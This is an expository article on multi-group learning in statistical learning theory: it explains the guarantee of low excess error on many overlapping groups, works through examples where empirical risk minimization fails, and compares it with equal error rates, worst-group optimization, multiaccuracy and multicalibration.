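# Multi-group learning: one predictor with low error on many overlapping groups

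## What the guarantee promises and why average accuracy does not deliver it

Multi-group learning is a problem in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new cases. The task is to train one predictor that, on every group in a chosen family, does nearly as well as the best available rule for that group. A group is any subset of the possible inputs, such as patients over 70 or patients of a particular clinic. Groups may overlap. For example, a 75-year-old patient of that clinic belongs to both groups.

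Predictors are usually judged by their average accuracy over the whole population, but one with a high average can still do very poorly on a group. A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, describe how this could happen in medical imaging. Some aggressive lung cancers are less common than other types, so training only for high overall accuracy may produce a classifier whose mistakes are mostly on scans of the aggressive ones. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, similarly points out that a model predicting adverse outcomes for patients might be far less accurate on older patients, or on one clinic's patients, than a different model of the same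 kind.

### Ordinary learning and its average-case guarantee

In supervised learning, a learner receives training examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and outputs a predictor $f$ for new inputs. The standard theory, as presented by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. A loss function puts a number on each mistake. For yes-or-no labels the common choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The average loss is then the error rate,

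$$L(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y].$$

The learner does not know the distribution and so cannot compute $L(f)$, but it can compute the average loss on the training data. Choosing the rule with the lowest training loss can fail badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a rule that memorizes the training set. It returns the recorded label for any input it has seen and 0 for any other input. Its training loss is zero, but if half of all cases have the label 1 and no single input is likely to come up twice, it is wrong on about half of new cases.

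The standard remedy is to fix a set of candidate rules, $H$, before looking at the data, and to search only there. The members of $H$ are called hypotheses, and choosing the one with the lowest average loss on the training data is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The set $H$ also serves as a yardstick. In the agnostic setting nobody assumes that any hypothesis is perfect, so the learner's aim is to come close to the best one in $H$, which for this reason also goes by the name of comparison class. The agnostic guarantee reads: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

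$$L(f) \le \min_{h \in H} L(h) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in accuracy, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the training data are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

ERM meets this guarantee once there is enough data, and the proof is short. Suppose the sample is large enough that the training loss $L_n(h)$ of every hypothesis lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true error $L(h)$. Let $\hat h$ be the hypothesis that ERM returns and $h^*$ the best one in $H$. Then

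$$L(\hat h) \le L_n(\hat h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le L_n(h^*) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where the middle step holds because no hypothesis has a lower training loss than $\hat h$.

How much data this takes depends on how rich $H$ is. For a finite class, the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size. For an infinite class, it depends instead on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. An example is the infinite class of rules "positive if blood pressure is above $t$", one for each number $t$. These rules can label any single patient positive or negative, depending on $t$, but if two patients have different readings, no rule labels only the one with the lower reading positive. The VC dimension is therefore 1. This low dimension reflects how few labelings the rules can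 produce on a finite sample. On 100 patients with different readings, they produce only 101 of the $2^{100}$ possible labelings.

### The guarantee for every group at once

Write $G$ for the family of groups. The group error of a predictor is its error rate among members of one group,

$$L(f \mid g) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid x \in g].$$

The multi-group guarantee is the agnostic guarantee with group errors in place of the overall error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every group $g$ in $G$,

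$$L(f \mid g) \le \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon.$$

On every group, the predictor's error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest error that any hypothesis in $H$ achieves on that group. (If $H$ is infinite and has no best member for the group, the greatest lower bound of the errors replaces the minimum.) The difference between the predictor's error and this lowest error is its group excess error.

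The minimum over hypotheses comes after "for every group", so each group has its own comparator. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the best hypothesis for patients over 70 errs on 11 percent of them, and a quite different hypothesis errs on 4 percent of one clinic's patients. The predictor must then err on at most 13 percent of the over-70s and at most 6 percent of the clinic's patients, even though there may be no single hypothesis that comes near both figures. The words "for every group" also appear inside the probability statement, so the guarantee holds for all groups simultaneously, including one that an auditor picks after seeing the data.

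The promise is relative. If every hypothesis in $H$ does badly on some group, the predictor may do badly there too.

The idea grew out of research on fairness. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, argued that in settings such as small loans, honors classes or drug prescriptions, a group often wants accurate prediction for its own members, whatever the error on other groups. They called a rule unfair to a group if some other rule in a given family performs significantly better on that group. In their sequential setting, people arrive one at a time, the system predicts each outcome before learning it, and the data need not come from a fixed distribution. For each group they bounded the regret, which is the system's total loss on the group's members minus the total loss of the best fixed rule for that group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group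 Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalized the version for a fixed training sample. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ accounts for "probably" and $\varepsilon$ for "approximately".

Rothblum and Yona require the bound only for groups whose mass, the probability that a random person belongs to the group, is at least a parameter $\gamma$, because a training sample may contain nobody from a very small group. Other papers weaken the bound for small groups instead. Okoroafor bounds the mass-weighted excess error, which is the group excess error multiplied by the group's mass. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) similarly measures the probability that a random person both belongs to the group and receives a wrong prediction, without dividing by the group's mass.

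Dividing the mass-weighted bound by a group's mass gives the plain bound for that group. A mass-weighted bound of 0.01 limits the excess error to 0.02 on a group that makes up 50 percent of the population, to 0.2 on a group that makes up 5 percent, and to 1 on a group that makes up 1 percent, which rules out nothing. For a small group, the same $\varepsilon$ is therefore a much weaker guarantee in the weighted version than in the plain one, so comparing two results requires knowing which version each one uses.

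When the loss is the error rate, the requirements for overlapping groups cannot conflict, because one predictor has the lowest possible error on every group at once, whatever $G$ and $H$ are. This predictor gives each input its more likely label, which minimizes the chance of a mistake on every input. A group's error is the average of those chances over its members, so it is minimized too. The argument requires a loss that averages over individuals, and Rothblum and Yona show that the requirements do conflict for some other losses. However, the learner does not know which label is more likely for each input. When inputs have many features, most inputs occur at most once in the training data, so the learner cannot estimate the more likely label separately for each one.

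### Three regions and two groups

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which ERM fails. The population splits into three regions, A, B and C, each with mass 1/3. Half the people in A, two thirds of those in B and none of those in C have a positive label. Group 1 consists of A and B, and group 2 consists of B and C, so the groups share region B. The comparison class holds only two hypotheses, "always positive" and "always negative".

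"Always negative" is wrong about everyone with a positive label, so its overall error is the average of 1/2, 2/3 and 0, which is 7/18. "Always positive" is wrong about everyone with a negative label, so its overall error is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1, which is 11/18. Given a reasonably large sample, ERM therefore returns "always negative".

In group 1, "always positive" has an error rate of 5/12 (the average of 1/2 and 1/3) and "always negative" has an error rate of 7/12, so the target is 5/12. In group 2, the rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the best hypothesis is "always negative" and the target is 1/3.

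| Predictor | Overall error | Error on group 1 (A and B) | Error on group 2 (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 11/18 | 5/12 | 2/3 |
| Always negative (ERM's choice) | 7/18 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Positive on A and B, negative on C | 5/18 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Positive on A, negative on B and C | 7/18 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| *Target: best hypothesis for the column* | 7/18 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

ERM's choice misses group 1's target by 1/6, and the only other hypothesis misses group 2's target by 1/3, so no member of $H$ meets the guarantee if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6.

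More data would not help here, because the errors in the table are population errors. A learner with unlimited data would still pick "always negative", which has zero overall excess error. ERM correctly selects the single hypothesis that is best on average, but that is a different goal from low error on every group.

Choosing between the two hypotheses at random cannot meet both targets either. Suppose the predictor answers "positive" with the same probability $p$ for everyone. Its excess error is $(1-p)/6$ on group 1 and $p/3$ on group 2. The larger of these is smallest at $p = 1/3$, where each group's error is still 1/9 above its target.

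The rule that works is in the third row. It answers "positive" for members of group 1 and "negative" for everyone else, which matches group 1's target exactly and beats group 2's by 1/6. The rule uses group membership to decide which hypothesis to apply, and it is not a member of $H$. Tosh and Hsu conclude that with richer classes, too, a learner will typically have to choose its predictor from outside the comparison class. They illustrate this with a picture of two overlapping groups of points in the plane whose best separating lines differ. The third-row rule also lowers the overall error, from 7/18 to 5/18. In general, adding the whole population to $G$ as one more group protects the average.

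### Why overlap is the hard part

The problem is almost trivial when no two groups overlap. For finitely many disjoint groups, *Algorithms for multi-group learning* (Hsu, 2023) describes running ERM separately on each group's training examples, then predicting on a new input with the hypothesis of the group that contains it. Within each group this is ordinary learning, so the ordinary guarantee applies.

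A single hypothesis can have high error on one group even when the groups are disjoint. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes a population in which one feature predicts the label perfectly, but in opposite directions for a majority and a minority. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group membership classifies everyone in the majority correctly and misclassifies everyone in the minority. Adding group membership as an input does not fix this, because a linear classifier must give the predictive feature the same weight in both groups, and no such classifier does better than chance on both.

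Dwork and colleagues then prove more generally that, for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, there are two-group populations where the best single classifier has an overall error at least 1/4 higher than a pair of classifiers from the same family, one for each group. On such a population, for any single classifier, another member of the family would lower at least one group's error by 1/4 or more. The result for trees is more telling because a tree can branch on group membership, but the size limit still prevents it from classifying both groups well.

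When groups overlap, their separately trained hypotheses can disagree. In the three-region example, group 1's best hypothesis labels region B positive and group 2's labels it negative, but the predictor has to give one answer. Using group 2's label on region B produces the fourth row of the table, which leaves group 1 at 7/12, while using group 1's label meets the requirement for both groups. The two hypotheses alone don't determine which label to use.

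One could divide the population into cells of people who belong to exactly the same groups, and train a hypothesis for each cell. The easy recipe applies because the cells are disjoint. If the predictor is within $\varepsilon$ of the best hypothesis on every cell, it is within $\varepsilon$ of any fixed hypothesis on every group, because a group is a union of cells and its error is a weighted average of theirs. But ten groups can produce 1,024 cells and twenty can produce more than a million, most of them with few training examples or none. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their method, writing that it was unclear "which intersectionalities to consider, or how far to subdivide".

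Another response is to blame the comparison class. Had ERM searched a richer set of rules, it would have found the good predictor by itself. There is something to this, and one can say exactly how rich the set must be. Call it $F$, and suppose $F$ contains $H$ and has the following property: take any rule in $F$, replace its predictions on any one group by those of any hypothesis in $H$, and the result is again in $F$. Now let $f$ be a rule whose overall error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $F$. Pick a group $g$ and a hypothesis $h$, and let $f'$ be the rule that follows $h$ on $g$ and $f$ everywhere else. The two rules differ only on $g$, and $f'$ is in $F$, so

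$$\Pr[x \in g]\,\bigl(L(f \mid g) - L(h \mid g)\bigr) = L(f) - L(f') \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the mass-weighted form of the multi-group guarantee. In the three-region example, replacing "always negative" with "always positive" on group 1 lowers the overall error by 1/9. This is group 1's mass (2/3) times the amount by which ERM's error on the group exceeded the target (1/6).

So average accuracy does deliver the guarantee when the learner searches a class with this replacement property. But such a class can be very large, because repeated replacements produce rules of the form "if in this group, use this hypothesis; otherwise, if in that group, use that one", and so on. Tosh and Hsu bound the number of distinct rules of this kind by $|H|^{|G|+1}\,|G|^{|G|}$, which is about 20 trillion for two hypotheses and ten groups. The amount of data that ERM needs depends on the logarithm of this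 bound, which is only about 31 in this example. However, the logarithm grows slightly faster than the number of groups, and the bound becomes useless for a very large or infinite family of groups.

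## How it differs from equal error rates, worst-group error and calibration

The multi-group guarantee compares the predictor's error on each group with the error of the best hypothesis for that group. Someone who wants to protect groups may need a different comparison. Parity criteria compare the groups with one another, worst-group methods use only the highest group error, and calibration criteria compare predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs.

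### Equal error rates

A parity criterion requires some statistic to be the same or nearly so in every group. The statistic can be the rate of positive predictions, the false positive rate (the share of people with a negative label who receive a positive prediction), the false negative rate, or the group error.

Suppose two clinics each have half the patients. The best hypothesis errs on 5 percent of patients at clinic 1 and on 20 percent at clinic 2, where outcomes depend more on chance. A predictor that matches both figures has no excess error on either group, but the clinics' error rates differ by 15 percentage points. One way to close the gap is to reverse the prediction for a random sixth of clinic 1's patients. Clinic 1's error rate rises to 5/6 × 5 percent + 1/6 × 95 percent = 20 percent, the same as clinic 2's. Clinic 1 now has 150 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, and nobody at clinic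 2 is better off. The altered predictor fails the multi-group guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.15.

Rothblum and Yona warn that, as the family of groups gets richer, parity may be attainable only by making trivial predictions or by deliberately making worse predictions for some groups. In an extreme case, one group's labels are fair coin tosses, so every predictor errs on half of that group's members. Equal error rates then require an error rate of one half on every other group too, which is no better than guessing.

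Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, separates fairness criteria that the true outcome probabilities always satisfy from criteria that they may fail. Equal error rates are a criterion they may fail. Someone who knew every patient's true probability and always predicted the more likely label would still make more mistakes at a clinic where outcomes are less certain. The same rule meets the multi-group guarantee for every family of groups.

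A gap in accuracy between groups does not show whether a different model would have done better on the group with lower accuracy. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, cite the Gender Shades study of three commercial face recognition systems. All were roughly 90 percent accurate at detecting gender, but accuracy differed by as much as 34 percent between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Perhaps every model of that kind does worse on some faces, or perhaps a different model would have done much better on them. There is excess error only in the second case. In their own gender-detection experiment, Kim and colleagues corrected a standard model. This raised its accuracy on minority groups with little effect on groups where accuracy was already high, so at least part of that model's gap was avoidable.

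However, a gap in error rates can itself harm a group, for example when groups compete for limited places. Suppose a program has 100 places, and two schools each have 100 qualified applicants. A test recognizes 90 of them at the first school and 60 at the second, and a lottery among those 150 fills the places. On average, the first school gets 60 places and the second gets 40. If no available test does better for the second school, this test meets the multi-group guarantee for its applicants, but they still lose places because the test works better for their competitors. Making the test worse for the first school, so that it recognized only 60 applicants there too, would help the second school. Each school would then get 50 places on average, and qualified applicants would still fill all 100.

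A group can also be harder to predict because of which features someone chose to record. Rothblum points out that these features may be informative about the general population but leave out what matters for a protected group. A developer who only has to match the best hypothesis built on those features has no reason to collect better ones. A parity requirement gives the developer a reason, but the developer could also meet it by lowering accuracy for other groups. Publishing each group's error next to its excess error helps show both where the features may be inadequate and where accuracy has been lowered.

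### The error of the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, seeks the predictor whose highest group error is as low as possible:

$$\min_f \max_{g \in G} L(f \mid g).$$

As Tosh and Hsu explain, minimizing worst-group error belongs to a wider family of methods that guard against the worst test distribution in a known set. In group DRO, the set contains one distribution for each group. This objective makes sense when the absolute level of error matters, for example when a device must not err on more than 10 percent of any group.

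The trouble is that one very noisy group can decide the outcome. Suppose the comparison class contains two hypotheses with these error rates:

| Hypothesis | Noisy group | Easy group | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| $b$ | 41% | 2% | 41% |

Group DRO selects $a$, whose error is one percentage point lower than that of $b$ on the noisy group but 28 points higher on the easy one. Hypothesis $b$ meets the multi-group guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, while $a$ has an excess error of 0.28 on the easy group. A richer class does not necessarily fix this. A predictor with 40 percent error on the noisy group and 2 percent on the easy one would be better than both, but its worst-group error would only tie with that of $a$, so the objective would not favor it over $a$.

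The remedy is to minimize the largest group excess error instead, which the multi-group guarantee limits to $\varepsilon$.

A multi-group predictor also does well by the worst-group standard, at least relative to $H$. For any fixed hypothesis, the lowest achievable error on a group is no higher than that hypothesis's error there. Therefore

$$\max_g L(f \mid g) \le \max_g \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \le \min_{h \in H} \max_g L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon.$$

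Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off group can therefore use a multi-group predictor, since its worst-group error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest that any single hypothesis achieves. A predictor that meets this worst-group bound can still fail the multi-group guarantee, as hypothesis $a$ shows.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Many systems output a probability $p(x)$ instead of a yes-or-no answer. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. The score is calibrated if about 30 percent of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the adverse outcome it predicts, and likewise for every other score. A score can be calibrated over all patients and still be systematically too high for one group and too low for another.

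Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced a remedy in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Let $g(x)$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let the label $y$ be 1 or 0. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in every group to be close to the average outcome:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[g(x)(p(x)-y)]\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

Multicalibration requires this for each predicted value separately, and adds up the discrepancies:

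$$\sum_v \bigl|\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\,(v-y)]\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}$ is 1 when the prediction equals $v$ and 0 otherwise. In both definitions, the discrepancies include the group's mass as a factor, as mass-weighted excess error does.

Neither condition is enough if the tests are only the groups themselves. Suppose half of a group's members have the outcome, and some hypothesis identifies them perfectly. A constant score of 0.5 satisfies both conditions exactly on this group, but it doesn't distinguish members who have the outcome from those who don't. The remedy is to add a test for each pair of a group $g(x)$ and a hypothesis $h(x)$, using the product $g(x)h(x)$, where $h$ takes the values $+1$ and $-1$. The constant score fails this test because it is too low where $h$ is $+1$ and too high where $h$ is $-1$.

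With these tests, multicalibration yields the multi-group guarantee. Let $f$ answer "positive" when $p(x) \ge 1/2$, and take $\alpha = 0$ for simplicity. Then, with all averages over members of $g$,

$$\begin{aligned}
L(h \mid g) &= \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)(2y-1)] \\
&= \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)(2p(x)-1)] \\
&\ge \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[|2p(x)-1|\bigr] = L(f \mid g).
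\end{aligned}$$

The first line restates the error rate, because the product $h(x)(2y-1)$ is 1 when $h$ is right and $-1$ when it is wrong. The second line uses multiaccuracy for the test $g(x)h(x)$. The final equality uses calibration on $g$, which implies that among members with score $v$, $f$ errs on a fraction equal to the smaller of $v$ and $1-v$. When the conditions hold only up to $\alpha$, the same steps bound the group's excess error by $2\alpha$ divided by the group's mass. For this bound to be 0.02 on a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, $\alpha$ must be 0.0005.

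Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proved more generally that a predictor multicalibrated over products of groups and hypotheses competes with the best hypothesis on each group for every convex loss that does not change too steeply, again with an error term divided by the group's mass. If small decision trees describe both the groups and the hypotheses, with depths $d_1$ and $d_2$, multicalibration over trees of depth $d_1 + d_2$ is enough. Users can choose the loss after training and convert the probabilities into decisions accordingly. For example, a predicted probability of infection might inform both whether someone may go for a walk and whether they may work in a nursing home, where a mistake does far more harm. This is a good reason to prefer multicalibration over a classifier trained for one loss. Rothblum and Yona's original multi-group algorithm used a similar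 approach, based on a relative of multicalibration called outcome indistinguishability.

The proof above uses only part of multicalibration, namely calibration on each group and multiaccuracy on the products. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that multiaccuracy plus overall calibration is enough to match the best hypothesis on average over the whole population, with complexity comparable to that of multiaccuracy alone. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a similar theorem for many losses at once, including nonconvex ones. But overall calibration does not ensure calibration within a particular group, which the proof for that group needs.

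Multiaccuracy without calibration is much weaker. Kim and colleagues bounded the error it permits on a group when the input fully determines the label. Tosh and Hsu restated this bound for the product tests:

$$L(f \mid g) \le 4 \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + \frac{2\alpha}{\Pr[x \in g]}.$$

One factor of 2 comes from rounding, since a prediction that rounds to the wrong label may be off by only 1/2. The other arises because a hypothesis with values $+1$ and $-1$ is off by 2 whenever it is wrong. If the best hypothesis errs on 1 percent of the group, the first term is 4 percent, which may be acceptable, but if it errs on 5 percent, the term is 20 percent. At 12.5 percent, the term reaches 50 percent, and the bound is no better than the error rate of random guessing.

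A result of Casacuberta and colleagues implies that part of this looseness is avoidable. If the predictor answers "positive" at random with probability $p(x)$ instead of rounding, the factor falls from 4 to 2, even with noisy labels. An example by Tosh and Hsu shows that it can fall no further. Take a group in which everyone has a positive label and three types of members make up 80, 10 and 10 percent. The hypothesis is wrong only about the third type, so its error is 10 percent. The predictor outputs 1 for the first type and 0 for the other two, so its error is 20 percent. The predictor still passes the product test perfectly, because its mistakes on the second and third types enter the test with opposite signs and cancel.

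Casacuberta and colleagues also construct a case in which the best hypothesis errs on at most a quarter of the population, but no rule based on the multiaccurate predictions alone beats guessing. Among the people who receive any given prediction, half have a positive label. Calibration excludes this case, because a calibrated predictor would have to output 1/2 for everyone, and the product tests would then detect the problem. Multiaccuracy is easy to obtain, though, because minimizing squared loss over a base class already yields it, as Casacuberta and colleagues note. It is therefore a sensible choice when every group has a nearly perfect hypothesis.

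### Which guarantee implies which

In the table, multiaccuracy is with respect to the product tests, and multicalibration is with respect to both the product tests and the groups. The predictor rounds its probabilities at 1/2.

| A predictor with | also has | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| The multi-group guarantee | Worst-group error within $\varepsilon$ of the best single hypothesis | (always) |
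| The multi-group guarantee | Group errors within $\varepsilon$ of one another | Every group has a hypothesis that makes no errors |
| Worst-group error at most $c + \varepsilon$ | The multi-group guarantee | No hypothesis has an error below $c$ on any group |
| Multicalibration up to $\alpha$ | Excess error at most $2\alpha$ divided by group mass | (always) |
| Multiaccuracy up to $\alpha$ | Error at most 4 times the group's best, plus $2\alpha$ divided by group mass | The input determines the label |

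Equal error rates imply none of the other guarantees, since a predictor that tosses a coin for everyone has an error of 1/2 on every group. The multi-group guarantee for the error rate does not imply calibration. If 60 percent of a group have a positive label and the recorded data doesn't distinguish its members, predicting "positive" for all of them gives the lowest possible error. But that prediction is off by 0.4 if it is read as a probability of 1.

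### How much more data multicalibration needs

Collina and colleagues showed in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to achieve multicalibration error $\varepsilon$ when the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The original multicalibration algorithm needed about $1/\varepsilon^7$ examples by the same measure of error.

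Ordinary calibration takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, because the learner can estimate the average outcome and predict it for everyone. The same rate holds for a fixed number of groups if the learner estimates the average outcome separately in each cell of people who belong to exactly the same groups, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of cells.

The proof that larger families need more data uses a population spread over $m$ positions on a line, where $m$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon$ and the probability of a positive label rises in steps from one end to the other. A fairly small family of groups is enough to reveal errors at any position, so a multicalibrated predictor must estimate these probabilities with an average error of about $1/m$. Estimating one probability that precisely takes about $m^2$ examples, so estimating all $m$ takes about $m^3$.

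For the mass-weighted multi-group guarantee, Okoroafor proves a rate of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as much data for multi-group learning and eight times as much for multicalibration. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $1/\varepsilon^3$ is 1,000,000, though actual sample sizes also depend on constants, logarithms and the complexity of the classes.

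The gap can widen when the class of tests is too large to list and the learner can search it only through an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the best member of the class on weighted data. Okoroafor shows that about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples are then enough for multicalibration, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. For $d$ between roughly $1/\varepsilon$ and a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$, no learner that makes a reasonable number of oracle calls can use substantially fewer. With unlimited computation, $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice. Multi-group learning does not need extra examples in this way if the oracle can search over groups and hypotheses jointly.

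Someone who only wants to choose the loss later may not need full multicalibration. Okoroafor cites an earlier method for learning randomized omnipredictors, which compete with the best hypothesis for many losses at once. The number of examples it needs is about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the complexity of a class derived from those losses.

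## Choosing the groups, the comparison class and the loss

A developer using the multi-group guarantee must choose the group family $G$, the comparison class $H$ and the loss. The guarantee covers only the groups in $G$, and it limits the predictor's loss on each group only relative to the best hypothesis in $H$ for that group. For some losses, no predictor can meet the guarantee.

### Named groups, intersections and richer families

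The simplest family is a list of groups based on recorded attributes. In an experiment on Californian employment data, Hsu used twelve groups: the whole population, seven groups by race, two by sex and two by age. Outsiders can read and debate such a list, and most of its groups have plenty of training examples. However, group membership must be a function of the input, so the attributes must also be recorded for new cases.

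A predictor can do well on each group in $G$ but poorly where the groups intersect. Blum and Lykouris mention an example by Kearns and colleagues in which a classifier is fair by gender and by race separately, but discriminates heavily against Black women. The same can happen with excess error. Suppose younger men, younger women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of the population, and the only hypothesis in $H$ errs on 10 percent of each. Another predictor makes no mistakes on younger men and older women but errs on 20 percent of younger women and older men. Its error is 10 percent among men, among women, among younger people and among older people, so it has no excess error on any of them. On younger women, its excess error is 0.1. Adding the intersections to $G$ rules this predictor out for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1.

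Small decision trees define a richer family of groups. Each tree sorts people by their answers to a few yes-or-no questions, and a group consists of everyone who reaches certain endpoints. One such group might be "over 70 with kidney disease, or under 70 and taking a certain drug", which few people would think to list. The table shows how many groups ten yes-or-no attributes can generate, including the whole population.

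| Family | Number of groups | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each attribute separately | 21 | 3.0 |
| Intersections of at most two attributes | 201 | 5.3 |
| Intersections of any number of attributes | 59,049 | 11.0 |
| Decision trees with three levels of questions | at most 2.56 billion | 21.7 |

The amount of data the best methods need grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, prove that no method can improve on this dependence in general. The logarithm of the number of hypotheses adds to that of the number of groups. With 1,000 hypotheses, moving from the first row to the last raises the sum from about 10 to about 29, so the data requirement roughly triples while the number of groups grows more than a hundred million times. Computation is a bigger obstacle than data, since no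 learner can go through billions of groups one by one. Many groups in a rich family will also fall below the minimum group mass.

### Important groups that nobody has recorded

The main reason to accept this drawback is hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses this term for data with unrecognized subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, performance and clinical consequences.

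In their most striking example, they examined how well a neural network detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then measured the network's AUC, the probability that it gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Cases with a drain made up 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set, so they dominated the overall figure. But those patients were already being treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

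The gap alone does not establish excess error. Group membership also cannot depend on the label, so the developer would have to use "X-rays without a drain" as the group rather than "pneumothorax without a drain". If 2 percent of those X-rays show a pneumothorax, a predictor that never reports one has an error rate of only 2 percent on the group. Even with this group in $G$, the developer would therefore need a loss that penalizes a missed case more than a false alarm.

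A rich family can protect a hidden group $S$ that is not in $G$, provided that some group $g$ in $G$ approximates it closely. Write $g \triangle S$ for the set of people who belong to exactly one of the two. The condition, which Hsu states with $\eta = \varepsilon$, is

$$\Pr[x \in g \triangle S] \le \eta \,\min\{\Pr[x \in g],\ \Pr[x \in S]\}.$$

Under this condition, the distribution of a random member of $g$ and that of a random member of $S$ coincide except for a fraction of at most $\eta$. For any loss between 0 and 1, a predictor's average losses on the two sets therefore differ by at most $\eta$. Applying this once to the predictor $f$ and once to a hypothesis $h$ gives

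$$L(f \mid S) \le L(f \mid g) + \eta \le L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon + \eta \le L(h \mid S) + \varepsilon + 2\eta.$$

The approximation therefore adds at most $2\eta$ to the error. This bound is useful for a small hidden group $S$ only if $g$ matches $S$ very closely. For example, if $S$ makes up 5 percent of the population, $g$ is at least as large, and the two differ on 0.25 percent of the population, then $\eta$ is 0.05 and the extra error is at most 0.1. If $S$ makes up only 1 percent, the same disagreement gives an $\eta$ of at least 0.25 and a bound of at least 0.5, which is nearly useless.

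Nobody can check the condition for an unknown group, and it may well fail if the recorded attributes are poor predictors of membership. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes splitting the data by recorded attributes as the standard way to look for systematic failures in medical imaging, and notes that this cannot reveal failures due to image characteristics missing from clinical records. In mammography, for example, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a visible disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. A family of trees that split only on density, race and age may not come close to isolating those images, however many trees it contains.

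The developer therefore also needs better attributes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find them:

- Experts can list the relevant subclasses in advance and label them in the test data. For hip fractures, this showed that a network with a sensitivity of 98.1 percent found only 90 percent of subtle fractures, though there were just 38 of those. The method misses whatever the experts do not think of.
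- A reviewer can look for patterns in a model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. Rare subclasses are easy to overlook this way.
- An algorithm can cluster the cases by the network's internal features. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84 percent of a low-error cluster had drains, against 17 percent of a high-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known subclasses.

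A developer could then train, say, a drain detector and use its output to define a new group. The developer should do this with data other than the training sample, because the guarantee assumes that $G$ was fixed before the sample was drawn. The search for omitted groups can continue after release.

### What the comparison class promises

A weak comparison class $H$ gives a weak guarantee, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Suppose 30 percent of a group have a positive label. If $H$ contains only "always positive" and "always negative", the target is an error rate of 30 percent, which a predictor can reach by labelling every member negative. If $H$ also contains a blood-test rule that errs on 8 percent of the group, the target falls to 8 percent.

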